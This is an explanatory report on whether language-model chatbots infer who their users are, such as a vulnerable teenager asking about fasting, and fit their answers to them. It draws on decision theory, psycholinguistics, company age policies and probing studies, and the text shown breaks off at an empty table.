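# Can a language model know the world well and still misjudge who it is talking to?

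## Knowing the facts and knowing the listener

In work on chatbots, audience modelling means working out who a user is likely to be and fitting the answer to that person. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write from very large collections of text, and they answer people they cannot see. Tests of what these models know mostly use questions that could come from anyone. A high score is evidence of a good grasp of facts, but it doesn't show how the model will answer a particular person, and chatbot users include children, people who are ill and people in despair.

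Suppose a healthy man of forty asks how long a person can safely fast because a colleague has taken up fasting. A fifteen-year-old girl with an eating disorder asks the same question, in the same words, because she means to stop eating. The facts about the human body are the same for both. The limit depends on water, the body's reserves, illness and medication. A full answer that gives hours and days serves the man well. It would be the wrong answer for the girl even if every sentence in it were true, because she may take the largest number as a target. A better reply to her would give few numbers, explain that fasting is dangerous for someone who is still growing or already underweight, and ask how she has been eating.

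*World knowledge* is what a model gets right about facts and how things work, as measured by questions that contain no information about the asker. A *user model* is whatever a system represents about the person it is talking to, such as their age, state of mind, expertise and circumstances. *Audience modelling* means forming a user model and acting on it. A *vulnerability* is any circumstance, such as youth, illness, isolation or debt, that makes the same answer more dangerous for one person than for another.

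"Fasting is dangerous for people with eating disorders" is world knowledge, even though it is about a kind of person, while "The person typing now probably has an eating disorder" belongs to the user model. A system could give the general statement whenever asked and never connect it with the girl.

### Four steps between the question and a fitting answer

For the girl to get the right reply, four things have to go well.

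1. *Cues.* The conversation must contain something that sets her apart from the man. An explicit cue is a direct statement, such as "I am 15" or an age in the system prompt (the instructions an operator gives the model before the user types anything). An implicit cue suggests who she is without stating it, such as a remark about skipping lunch at school.
2. *Inference.* The system must get from the cues to a user model. It fails here if the remark about school lunch is on the screen and the system still represents an adult.
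3. *Use.* The user model must change the answer without anyone telling the system to let it. A system fails here if it would, when asked, describe the user as a teenager at risk, and yet gives her the man's answer.
4. *The rule.* Somebody must have settled what a good answer to such a user is, and settled it well. A system that recognises the girl and then recites a fasting schedule "for teens", or refuses to say another word to her, has followed a bad rule.

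In the first three cases the girl may receive exactly the same text, so you can't identify the fault from the text alone. The remedies differ, though. If she typed only the bare question, getting better at reading conversations won't help the system, and it has to ask her something or get information from elsewhere. If it missed a cue, it needs better inference. If its inference was sound but its answer ignored it, more training in guessing ages won't help. If the rule is bad, the people who write the rules have to fix it.

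### The choice as a calculation

Since the system cannot be certain who is asking, it has to choose an answer for several possible people at once. Decision theory has a standard way to set this out. Choose the answer *a* that maximises

Σ P(u | conversation) × V(a, u, facts)

where the sum runs over the possible users *u*. P(u | conversation) is the probability that the user is *u*, given everything in the conversation, and V(a, u, facts) is how good answer *a* would be for that user, given how the world works. The cues sit in "conversation", the inference is P, and the rule is V. Use is whether the system carries out the weighing at all, with its own P in it.

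Here are invented values for the fasting question, with the expected value of each answer if there is a 1% or a 10% chance that the girl is asking.

| Answer | Worth to the man | Worth to the girl | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full facts | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | −1.0 |
| Facts with limits and a check-in question | 7 | −5 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

If *p* is the chance that the listener is the girl, giving the full facts is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Giving the answer with limits is worth 7(1 − p) − 5p, or 7 − 12p. The two are equal when 98p = 3, so the answer with limits is better once *p* passes about 3%.

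That is far below even odds. At 10%, the user is still nine times as likely to be the man, and a system that wrote only for the most likely user would give the full facts and do badly on average. The low figure also means that a weak cue can change which answer is better. Suppose one asker in a hundred is such a girl, and the user adds a detail that girls like her are five times as likely to mention as healthy adults. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the user is such a girl rises from 1% to just under 5%, which is enough to change the better answer, though a healthy adult remains by far the best guess.

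The threshold equals the man's loss from the careful answer (3 points) divided by the sum of that loss and the girl's gain from it (95 points). If the full facts harmed her by only 10 points instead of 100, the threshold would be 37.5%. If the only alternative to the full facts were a refusal, worth 0 to the man and −5 to the girl, it would be about 9.5%. So a careful answer that still serves the man well is valuable partly because a system can justify giving it on weaker evidence.

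This arithmetic rests on the moral assumption that small losses to many adults can outweigh serious harm to one child. At 1%, there are ninety-nine men for every girl. Withholding the full facts would spare her a loss of 95 points, but the men would lose 297 points in total, so the formula favours giving the full facts. Someone who thinks that no amount of mild inconvenience to adults can outweigh serious harm to a child will reject that trade, set the harm much higher, and end up with a threshold close to zero. Facts about fasting or the user can't settle this disagreement, because it is about the rule for weighing harms.

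The formula does show that a system can have one kind of knowledge without the other. A system could have every fact about fasting right and still put the chance that it is talking to the girl at 0.1%, whatever she writes. It would give her the full facts every time, and teaching it physiology would not change that. Another system might recognize her at once but be badly wrong about what fasting does to her.

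P seems to depend on world knowledge too, which is a reason to expect the two to improve together. To infer an age from a remark about school lunch, a system needs to know who eats school lunches, and a model that has learned enough about people has learned a good deal about how frightened fifteen-year-olds write. But a model can have the knowledge an inference requires and still fail to draw it while answering a question about something else, or draw it and fail to act on it. In principle, then, a model's world knowledge could improve without P improving, and whether this happens in actual language models has to be measured.

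### How people fit speech to a listener

Psychologists and linguists studied the difference between knowing the facts and knowing the listener in people long before chatbots existed. In *Audience design in meaning and reference*, Clark and Murphy (1982) gave the name "audience design" to the way speakers build each utterance for particular listeners. Speakers rely on common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that both parties think they share. They estimate it from the communities both belong to, what both have seen or experienced together, and what either has already said in the conversation. A chatbot that receives one typed question from a stranger has almost none of this evidence.

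Listeners assume that the speaker had them in mind. Clark and Murphy describe an experiment in which a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Reagan standing next to his budget director, David Stockman, whose face was much less familiar. When the researcher asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", students named Reagan. When the question was "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of twenty thought it was about him. Both questions said "this man", and the students worked out which man from what the speaker seemed to expect them to know. If readers treat a chatbot's answers the same way, the girl will assume that the number of days it gives applies to her.

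The linguist Allan Bell argued that people change how they speak mainly in response to their listeners. An earlier theory attributed this variation to how much attention speakers pay to their own speech. As evidence against that theory, Bell (1984), in *Language style as audience design*, cited New Zealand newscasters who read the news for more than one station from the same studios on the same day. Their pronunciation changed consistently with the station, though they were unlikely to be paying more attention to their speech for one station than for another. Bell also reanalysed another researcher's recordings of a travel agency assistant. With clients from the three occupational classes below the assistant's own, the assistant's pronunciation moved on average about 55% of the way towards theirs.

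People's inferences about a listener can also be wrong. Bell recounts an experiment in Thailand in which speakers talked to two native speakers of standard Thai, one ethnically Thai and the other ethnically Chinese. With the Chinese listener, they shifted towards Chinese-influenced vowels because they were adapting to how they assumed that listener spoke, and this took them further from how the listener actually spoke. Of the four steps, the failure was in inference rather than use, so more willingness to adapt would only have made the result worse.

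Shatz and Gelman (1973), in *The development of communication skills*, found that four-year-olds simplify their speech for two-year-olds, much as adults do. Four-year-olds know very little about the world, so at least a basic form of audience modelling does not require extensive world knowledge. Adapting speech to a small child can also mean saying more. According to *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?*, adults in search tasks give young children more colour words than the task strictly requires, and children's own skill at tailoring what they say keeps improving with age and experience.

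### Knowing what someone can see, and forgetting it

The human result closest to a failure of use comes from Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and perceive. An adult participant faced a grid of objects, and a "director" gave instructions for moving them. Beforehand, the participant hid one object in a bag, and so knew that the director could not tell what was in it. Sometimes the director referred to an object they could both see, but used words that fitted the hidden object better. For example, the director might say "the tape" when a cassette was in view and a roll of tape was in the bag.

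*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports that participants in the study tried to move the hidden object in 30% of these critical cases. In four opportunities, 71% of participants did so at least once, compared with none in a control condition where the hidden object did not fit the words. The errors continued in a second experiment, in which participants believed that the director was mistaken about what the bag held. Keysar and colleagues called this a "stark dissociation" between being able to tell one's own beliefs from another person's and routinely doing so when interpreting what that person says. Participants had the cue they needed, and the inference was trivial because they had filled the bag themselves. A later paper, *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, reports that swapping roles with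 the director during practice did not help either.

Hawkins and Goodman dispute what the errors mean. The director in the original study followed a script, and a real speaker who knew that some objects were out of sight would have been more precise than "the tape". Listeners who expect that precision can reasonably pick whatever fits the words best. In a small replication with scripted instructions, they found errors in 43% of critical cases. When the directors could choose their own words, the figure was 24%, and many of the remaining errors came from two sets of objects, hairbrushes and erasers, for which even the more careful descriptions were ambiguous. *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) reports a larger experiment with 116 pairs, in which the error rate was 51% with the script and 20% without it.

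This changes the explanation more than the finding. A listener who reached for the bag still made the decision without using something they knew. According to the newer account, that listener was saving effort and had fair reason to think the speaker would do the work. A similar misunderstanding may arise between a chatbot and its user if the girl assumes the system would warn her of any danger, while the system is set up on the assumption that a user with a relevant illness will mention it.

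A chatbot giving an answer is in the director's position, however, and directors do rather well in these experiments. In another part of the same work, Hawkins and colleagues had speakers describe simple shapes to a partner who might be able to see additional ones. Speakers used about one and a quarter more words on average when part of the grid was hidden from them, even though one word would have distinguished the target from the other shapes they could see. The model that best fitted this behaviour has nearly the same form as the fasting formula. In it, the speaker considers each object that could be behind the screen, weights it by its probability, and chooses the description with the best overall result after subtracting a penalty for additional words.

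The listeners also improved. Across both versions of the larger experiment, errors fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. They could learn from immediate feedback, because a wrongly moved object went back to its place and the pair had to try again.

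## Four answers to the question

Listeners in the tape-and-bag experiments got better because they saw each mistake immediately. A chatbot rarely gets that kind of correction. If the girl with the eating disorder reads a fasting schedule and closes the window, nothing in the conversation shows that the answer was wrong for her. A model therefore has to rely mostly on training to learn how to fit its answers to people. Disagreements about why chatbots misjudge their users are mostly about what training teaches.

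Some think that a model learns about users the way it learns about everything else, so a more capable model will judge them better. Others think that ordinary training doesn't teach models to judge their users, so developers have to add that ability. Models may also already be able to tell a good deal about their users but not act on it. Or conversations may often contain too little information for any model to tell who the user is. A model may fail one user because it had no cues and another because it ignored the cues it had, so more than one of these answers can be true.

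### The user is part of the world

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Given a stretch of writing, it learns to assign a high probability to the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The writing comes from many people who disagree with one another, and the training data usually doesn't identify the author. The model has to infer who is writing from the words, because what authors believe and want affects what they write next.

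Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, A, some believe another set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even though they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who lists statements he or she believes, and the articles are unsigned.

Suppose that A and B are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes only A always draws from A, while an author who believes everything draws from A half the time. Each new statement from A therefore doubles the odds that the author believes only A. If the odds start even, they are 32 to 1 after five statements in a row from A, or about 97%, and a predictor that tracks them will give a 98.5% chance that the next statement also comes from A. A predictor that ignores authorship can do no better than 50%, which is A's share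 of the encyclopedia. Identifying the author improves prediction, so a model trained to predict text needs no separate reward for doing it.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long, and then used a simple classifier to predict the author's type from the network's internal state. The classifier was right 98% of the time at the fifth token. If one token is one statement, that is close to the best possible accuracy, because an author who believes everything will open with five statements from the same set one time in sixteen. The inferred author also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-only articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

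The same thing happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled whether the model wrote praise or complaint. Andreas makes two claims based on cases like these. The first is that models predicting text sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of its author and of other people it mentions. The second is that these representations then shape what the models write. In this report's terms, the first claim is about inference and the second about use.

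Andreas discusses the writer of a text, not its reader, but the argument can be extended to chatbots because their users write too. The girl typed the first message, and a model that infers things about authors from their words should infer something about her from hers. A text can also reveal something about its intended reader, because people fit what they write to whoever will read it. To predict what a school nurse writes back to a frightened pupil, a model needs some information about the pupil. If that is right, who is typing is one more hidden fact about the world, and a model that gets better at inferring hidden facts will get better at inferring this one.

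However, the argument about writers doesn't fully apply to users. One author writes the whole encyclopedia article, so anything the model infers about the author bears directly on the next statement. In a chat, the assistant writes the next words, so what the model has inferred about the girl will affect them only if the answers in its training text varied with the person asking.

Even perfect prediction would not guarantee the best answer. Suppose everyone who answered the fasting question in the training text knew who was asking, and gave girls like her the careful answer and healthy adults the full facts. A perfect predictor reproduces the mix of answers that people gave, so after a message that leaves a 5% chance of such a girl, it gives the careful answer a probability of 5%. A system that samples from those probabilities will write the careful answer one time in twenty, and a system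 that always picks the most likely answer will never write it. The formula picks the answer that does the most good. With the invented values in the fasting table, that is the careful answer every time, because 5% is above the 3% threshold.

Andreas does not expect prediction alone to be enough either. The hope is that training on text teaches a model how beliefs and goals map to words, so that much less is left for later training, which gives the system goals to pursue. The same paper also includes evidence against relying on size alone. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are false, larger models of that period gave more wrong answers than smaller ones when they had only a generic prompt. A model that predicts text better also predicts other people's mistakes better, and it could likewise get better at predicting web pages about fasting whose writers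 did not have a sick fifteen-year-old in mind.

If this view is right, models' inferences about users, and the fit of their answers, should improve along with their scores on neutral questions as the models become more capable. Researchers can check this. If the scores rise but the models' judgement of users does not improve, then the user is not part of the world in the sense this view requires.

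### Audience modelling is a separate capability

Someone who thinks audience modelling is a separate capability can accept that prediction could teach it in principle, but object that the training material, and the way developers score the model on it, do little to reward audience modelling.

The first difficulty is the training text, which seldom names its reader. Nothing on a web page about fasting identifies who will read it or what they will do afterwards. Andreas gives the technical form of this worry, which is that learning a hidden variable without labels is hard and often produces wrong values. One reason is that different explanations can fit the same data equally well. If nearly every page about fasting addresses a healthy adult, a model that ignores readers will predict those pages as well as one that tracks them, so training cannot favour either. Andreas suggests that even a small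 number of documents with notes about the author's beliefs and goals, or about the social setting, might help a lot, as a few dozen annotations have done for programs that learn grammar. The difficulty also doesn't apply equally to all text, since children's books, letters and advice forums are full of writing fitted to a known kind of reader.

After this first stage, developers fine-tune the model on example conversations. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, the model is "only designed to play one participant", the assistant. Developers commonly train for that role by scoring the model only on the assistant's words. The *loss*, the quantity that training reduces, is then

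L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the assistant's tokens only.

The model still conditions on the user's message, but this loss doesn't reward predicting it. Earlier, a model that read "I skipped lunch at school again" was rewarded for predicting what a person who writes that would write next.

Such fine-tuning can still teach a model about users. Every term in the sum depends on the user's words, so training will adjust how the model reads them wherever that helps to predict the answer. Whether it helps depends on the example answers. Suppose the fasting question appears twice in the training set, once with the remark about school lunch and once without it. If the person who wrote the examples gave the same schedule both times, the model predicts best by ignoring the remark. A different answer for the schoolgirl would have trained the model, with the same loss, to take the remark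 into account. Whether the answers vary with the user therefore matters more than whether the user's words are left out of the score.

In the next stage, raters compare or grade answers, and developers train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. The raters are adults, they often look at one answer at a time, and they may know nothing about the user beyond the text on the screen. A rater who pictures someone like themselves will grade the answer for that person. In the fasting table, the full facts are worth 10 to a healthy adult and the careful answer 7. A rater who overlooks the remark about school lunch will give those scores whoever is asking, so a model that acts on the remark loses three points each time. Enough such grading could teach a model to ignore a cue it had understood. Some harms, such as a growing dependence on the chatbot, may not show in any single answer, so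 even an attentive rater may miss them.

None of this is built into language models. A developer could tell raters who the user is, hire teachers and nurses to write example answers, or train on whole conversations with the same person. People who see audience modelling as a separate capability want developers to take such steps deliberately and measure the result on its own.

That view comes naturally to people who build tests of chatbots for children or older adults, because a separate test is worth building only if good scores on general tests don't already show how well a chatbot will serve those users. But building one doesn't commit them to the view, since someone who believes that models recognise children and then ignore that fact would want the same test.

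If models without special training came to fit their answers to children and ill people as well as models trained to do so, the view would have little left to explain. It would be nearly as damaging to the view if a one-line instruction closed the gap, because one sentence in a prompt cannot give a model a capability it lacks.

### The ability exists and the model does not use it

A model can have an ability that its ordinary answers don't show. In the TruthfulQA work that Andreas describes, a model given a generic prompt answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the questions followed a passage about a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to answer truthfully, and fell below 20% when they followed a passage full of conspiracy theories. Neither passage contained facts relevant to the questions, so the prompts changed how much of the model's existing knowledge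 appeared in its answers.

Audience modelling may work in the same way. A chatbot can give a sensible estimate of the user's age when asked, then answer a question about fasting in the same conversation as though the user could be anyone. The training stages already described could produce this mismatch. A model first learns from text how schoolchildren write, then learns from example answers and ratings to address a generic adult. It may keep its knowledge of how schoolchildren write but stop using it when it answers.

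If a language model can already read people from their words, the hard part is done. Someone still has to write a policy for what a chatbot should do when it recognises a child or a person in distress, and train the model to follow it. This is a smaller job than giving the model a new capability.

Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, give a harsher answer that holds companies responsible. They tested five consumer chatbots and concluded that the chatbots can recognise child users but take no action. They call this "willful ignorance", and what a company knows matters legally. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to any other service with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's personal information. The researchers argue that a child who gives her age or school year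 in a chat has supplied that knowledge, and they note that some state laws also treat willful disregard of a user's age as knowledge. The companies' policies bar children under 13, except that Google allows them to use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts. The researchers propose age gating, which means blocking the child, asking a parent for consent, or moving the child to a suitable version of the product.

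Figueira and colleagues audited products rather than the models inside them, so their criticism differs slightly from the claim that a model fails to use what it infers. They looked for actions such as blocking a user or sending a child to a parent, most of which a company has to build into its software. A chatbot could fail such an audit even if all its answers suited a nine-year-old, and could pass by blocking every nine-year-old it detected, without ever adapting an answer to one.

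A correct estimate on request is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the request may itself prompt the inference. A model that can put the girl at about fifteen when asked may not have estimated her age at all while it was writing about fasting. A better test would be to tell the model to consider who the user might be, without naming an age. If the model can infer the age but doesn't do so unprompted, that instruction should improve its answers a great deal. If the answers improve only when the instruction supplies the age, then the model was not making the inference, and a policy on children would not help the children it didn't identify as such.

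### The conversation cannot settle who is typing

Better inference about users and better use of those inferences both require information about the user. If the girl and the healthy man type the same question and the model receives nothing else, it can't give them different answers except by chance. Its answer is in effect a policy for everybody who sends those words. Extra signals don't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI acknowledges in *Building towards age prediction* that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age".

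A company can either look for information about the user in their account or have the model choose an answer that works well across all the people who might have asked. In its documents on minors, OpenAI relies on the account. Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies more on the model's judgement about the message.

Suppose a thousand people send the bare fasting question, and ten of them are girls like the one in the example. With the values in the fasting table, giving everyone the full facts averages 8.9 points per person, and giving everyone the careful answer averages 6.9. The full facts are therefore the better choice, and all ten girls get the schedule. Now suppose the company has flagged 90 of the thousand accounts as probably belonging to minors, and nine of the ten girls are among them. One in ten people in the flagged group is such a girl, so the careful answer is better there, while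 the full facts remain better for everyone else. Giving each group its better answer raises the average to 9.5, and only one girl gets the schedule. This improvement comes from a fact that was not in the message, not from the model getting better at reading people.

OpenAI has introduced rules for teenage users that don't require the model to work out for itself that a user is a teenager. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec allowed rules to vary with "characteristics of the user (e.g., age)". Only OpenAI can set these rules, and neither developers nor users can override them. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) then announced Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. These commit ChatGPT to putting teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of help, being open about what users can expect, and treating teenagers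 neither as adults nor with condescension. According to a copy of the December 2025 edition on the developer site CSDN, the system may indicate that the model should follow these principles in a particular conversation.

The product identifies minors using the age people give at sign-up and an age-prediction system. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) marked the start of that system's wide rollout. When OpenAI announced the principles, it said that it would default to the under-18 experience if it was not confident of someone's age, and that adults would have ways to verify theirs. This default works like a low threshold, except that the fasting formula applies to each question separately, while an account setting keeps affecting a misjudged adult in later conversations.

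OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) set out the arrangement in its present form. OpenAI automatically places users in a separate version of ChatGPT if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they state an age between 13 and 17. This version has extra safeguards on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual or graphic content. Parents who have linked their accounts can receive safety notifications in limited high-risk situations, and OpenAI is adding notifications about eating disorders. The revised Under-18 section of the Model Spec goes beyond the earlier limits on romantic roleplay. It requires ChatGPT to avoid romantic language with these users, avoid fostering any emotional reliance on itself, and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. As worded, the placement rule would also cover a ten-year-old whom the system estimates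 to be under 18, although OpenAI wrote the principles for teenagers and does not allow younger children to use the service.

An account can keep a user's age on record after the conversation no longer includes it. OpenAI notes in the Model Spec that ChatGPT may cut off the older part of a very long conversation, so if a girl gave her age at the start, the model may no longer have it by the end. But an account set up this way records age and not other vulnerabilities, so a thirty-year-old woman with the same eating disorder gets the adult version. The arrangement also works less well outside OpenAI's own products. When another company builds an application on OpenAI's models, OpenAI says the model cannot tell whether anyone besides the developer is using it, let alone how old that person is.

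Anthropic took a different approach in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list of rules. Under the constitution, Claude should consider all the people who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would be best across that group. It should also avoid unfounded guesses about a user's age, which still allows well-founded ones.

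ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* gives the example of a user who asks which household chemicals could combine to make a dangerous gas. Claude should assume good intent and offer the information. The likely reasoning is that most people who ask want to avoid making the gas by accident, and a refusal would fail all of them to slow down the few who want to make it. But good intent doesn't settle the fasting question, because the full answer is dangerous for the girl even though she means no harm to anyone else. The model also has to consider how vulnerable the possible senders are.

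This approach works best when someone can write an answer that suits nearly everyone. Suppose a better careful answer to the fasting question is worth 9.5 to the healthy man instead of 7, and still −5 to the girl. If all thousand askers get it, the average is about 9.4. That is almost as good as the result with flagged accounts, and all ten girls get the careful answer without anyone having to estimate an individual's age. Where no such answer exists, and whatever protects the girl is nearly useless to the man, considering all the senders only shows how bad the trade-off is.

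Anthropic also uses accounts, but to keep minors out rather than to give them a different Claude. The company does not allow users under 18 to chat with Claude. According to The Verge Today, it already flags users who identify themselves as minors, and it is developing a system to detect "subtle conversational signs that a user might be underage" so it can disable their accounts. The company is willing to act on inferences from conversation, at least when closing an account after a pattern has built up. The constitution's caution about guessing concerns how Claude should answer the person it is talking to.

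If models could reliably identify children and people in distress from short, ordinary conversations, there would be much less need for account signals and little reason for the model to avoid guessing. Evidence that they can't would strengthen the case for both companies' approaches, but the choice between them would still depend on how accurate the account signals are and how often one answer can serve everyone.

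### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to five questions.

| Question | The user is part of the world | A separate capability | An ability the model does not use | Not settled by the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model represent the user? | Yes, and better with each advance | Poorly, unless developers train for it | Yes | Only as far as the cues allow |
| Does it use that representation? | Increasingly, because use helps prediction | Only if its training answers varied with the user | Not by default | It can't use what it never received |
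| How much can it know from the conversation? | A good deal | Enough to justify training | Enough to act on | Often too little |
| Does general ability help? | Yes, more than anything else | Not much by itself | With inference more than with use | Not when the cue is missing |
| Is guessing worth its costs? | More so as errors become rarer | Yes, if tests show it works | Yes, when the signs are clear | For OpenAI, through the account; for Anthropic, only on good grounds |

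The other answers are limited by how much information the conversation contains about the user. A bare question may contain none, in which case the model has nothing to represent or use, and greater general ability would not help. The views that blame the model can only be right about conversations that contain a cue, so testing them only on bare questions cannot show which is correct.

Whether user modelling improves with general ability matters most for what developers should do next. If it does, they can expect part of the problem to shrink with each new model, and money spent on special training data may be wasted within a year or two. If it doesn't and developers wait, children and ill people will get answers that become more accurate about the human body but no better suited to them.

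Measurement can answer the first four questions, at least in principle. Whether guessing is worthwhile also depends on how one weighs the harm to children the system misses against the harm to adults who must prove their age to get a direct answer. The threshold in the fasting example likewise depends on how one weighs the harms.

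## Whether models form a picture of the user

Researchers can test whether a model represents its user by asking it who wrote a text and checking the guess, or by looking for information about the user in the numbers the model computes as it reads. Asking is easier, but it only shows what the model can infer on request. Examining the numbers might show what the model has already inferred when it starts to answer, though the results are harder to interpret than they first seem.

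### Asking a model who wrote a text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran an early and influential test, prompted by the privacy concern that someone could give a stranger's forum posts to a language model and get back a profile of that person. They hand-labelled 520 public Reddit profiles, with about eleven comments each, for age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of and asked nine models for their three best guesses at each.

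GPT-4, the strongest of the nine models, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time (top-1 accuracy) and had the right value among its three guesses 95.2% of the time (top-3 accuracy). It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), and scored 78.3% on age. Larger models did better, with the smallest Llama 2 model scoring 51% and the largest 66%.

Many of the cues were implicit. In one example, a commenter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, ages and similar details, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from about 86%.

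These scores measure agreement with careful human readers, because the labels came from the researchers' reading and not from the Reddit users. The researchers also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details. A chatbot that has received one question about fasting has much less information about the user.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports similar figures for a model that inferred attributes from 240 synthetic conversations. The model inferred about nine attributes per conversation, or 43% of those it could have found. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. It was less accurate on mental-health attributes (74.6%) than on demographic and socioeconomic ones (80.4%), although the conversations disclosed the mental-health attributes more often.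 For the girl with the eating disorder, the mental-health attributes matter more.

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) compared GPT-4's personality ratings of 566 people with their own answers to a standard questionnaire. Each participant sent 15 messages to a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then filled in the questionnaire, and GPT-4 rated the same traits from the transcript. When the chatbot was instructed to draw out the user's personality, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.22 when the chatbot was told only to get to know the user, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary helpful assistant. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation between people that the ratings captured, which was about 20% in the first case and little more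 than 1% in the last.

The same model did the rating each time, so the difference came from the content of the conversations. People enjoyed the more probing conversations at least as much as the merely friendly ones, and they liked the plain assistant least. This gives some reason to think users wouldn't mind an answer to the fasting question that also asks them something.

### How a probe works

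A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at each layer. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, each list has 5,120 entries. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict some piece of information from such a list. Andreas used the same kind of classifier to identify authors in the imaginary encyclopedia.

To build a probe for child users, researchers take many conversations, some with children and some with adults, and record the activations at a chosen point in each. They then search for a list of weights, θ, that makes

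p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

close to 1 for the children and close to 0 for everyone else. Here x is the list of activations, and θ·x means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the results. The model itself stays as it was. If the weights also work on conversations that the researchers held back, the activations contain information about the user's age in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

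What a probe can show depends on the point at which the model's activations are recorded. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained two kinds of probe on Llama-2-Chat-13B. For the reading probes, they added a sentence about one attribute, such as "I think the age of this user is", after the user's last message and recorded the activations at the end of that sentence. These probes have the same weakness as a direct question, because the added sentence may prompt the model to infer the attribute. For the control probes, they added nothing and recorded the activations at the end of the user's message, when the model is about to answer.

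### Llama's picture of four attributes

Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status they knew, but could not find a suitable collection of real ones. Instead, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations and told them to make each one reflect a given user attribute. The age groups were under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 64, and over 64. As a check, they had GPT-4 guess the age group of the role-played users. Its guesses matched the assigned group 88% of the time, and most of the mismatches were between neighbouring groups.

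On held-back conversations, the reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time and the control probes 91% to 96%.

The researchers then tested whether the information affects what the model writes. They *steered* the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations while it writes:

x′ = x + N·v

Here v is the direction that the probe found and N is the strength of the push. For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, pushed once towards, say, an adolescent and once towards an older adult. GPT-4 then matched the two answers to the two users. With the control probes' directions, its matches were right for all 30 questions on age and on education, 29 on socioeconomic status and 28 on gender. Guessing would get about 15 right.

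Changing the model's representation of the user sometimes changed what it presented as fact, as well as its style. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After its representation of the user was pushed towards low socioeconomic status, it said that there were no direct flights.

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard, TalkTuner, that lets users see and change the probes' readings. They tried it with 19 people, who asked for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Guessing that everyone was an adult woman with a college education would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 had degrees, at least 17 were in the 18-to-64 group and 11 were women. Over all turns, the dashboard was more accurate for men (70.4%)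 than for women (58.6%).

The dashboard's mistakes are more informative. One man who had said nothing about his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model took him for a woman. The researchers saw several cases like this, where the probe was wrong about the user but matched how the model was treating them. This is expected if the probe reads the model's own picture of the user.

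### How much the words give away

A probe's score alone can't show how much the model contributed, because the attribute may be obvious from the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) checked this by training a classifier on the same role-played conversations without a language model, using only weighted counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The classifier predicted the four attributes with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.98 from the whole conversation, and 0.91 to 0.98 from the user's turns alone.

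Garg calls the score that such a simple description of the input allows the *floor*. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows, and the *headroom* is the distance between them. A probe can show that the model has worked out something beyond the obvious only within the headroom, so Garg measures the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 1 when the probe reaches the ceiling, 0 when it does no better than the word counts, and negative when it does worse. Garg could not estimate the true ceiling for these conversations and set it to 1. For gender, the reading probe scored 0.94 and the word-count floor is 0.92, so U is 0.02 / 0.08, or 0.25. Garg reports 0.27, calculated from unrounded scores.

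| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Word-count floor | Share of headroom the reading probe recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
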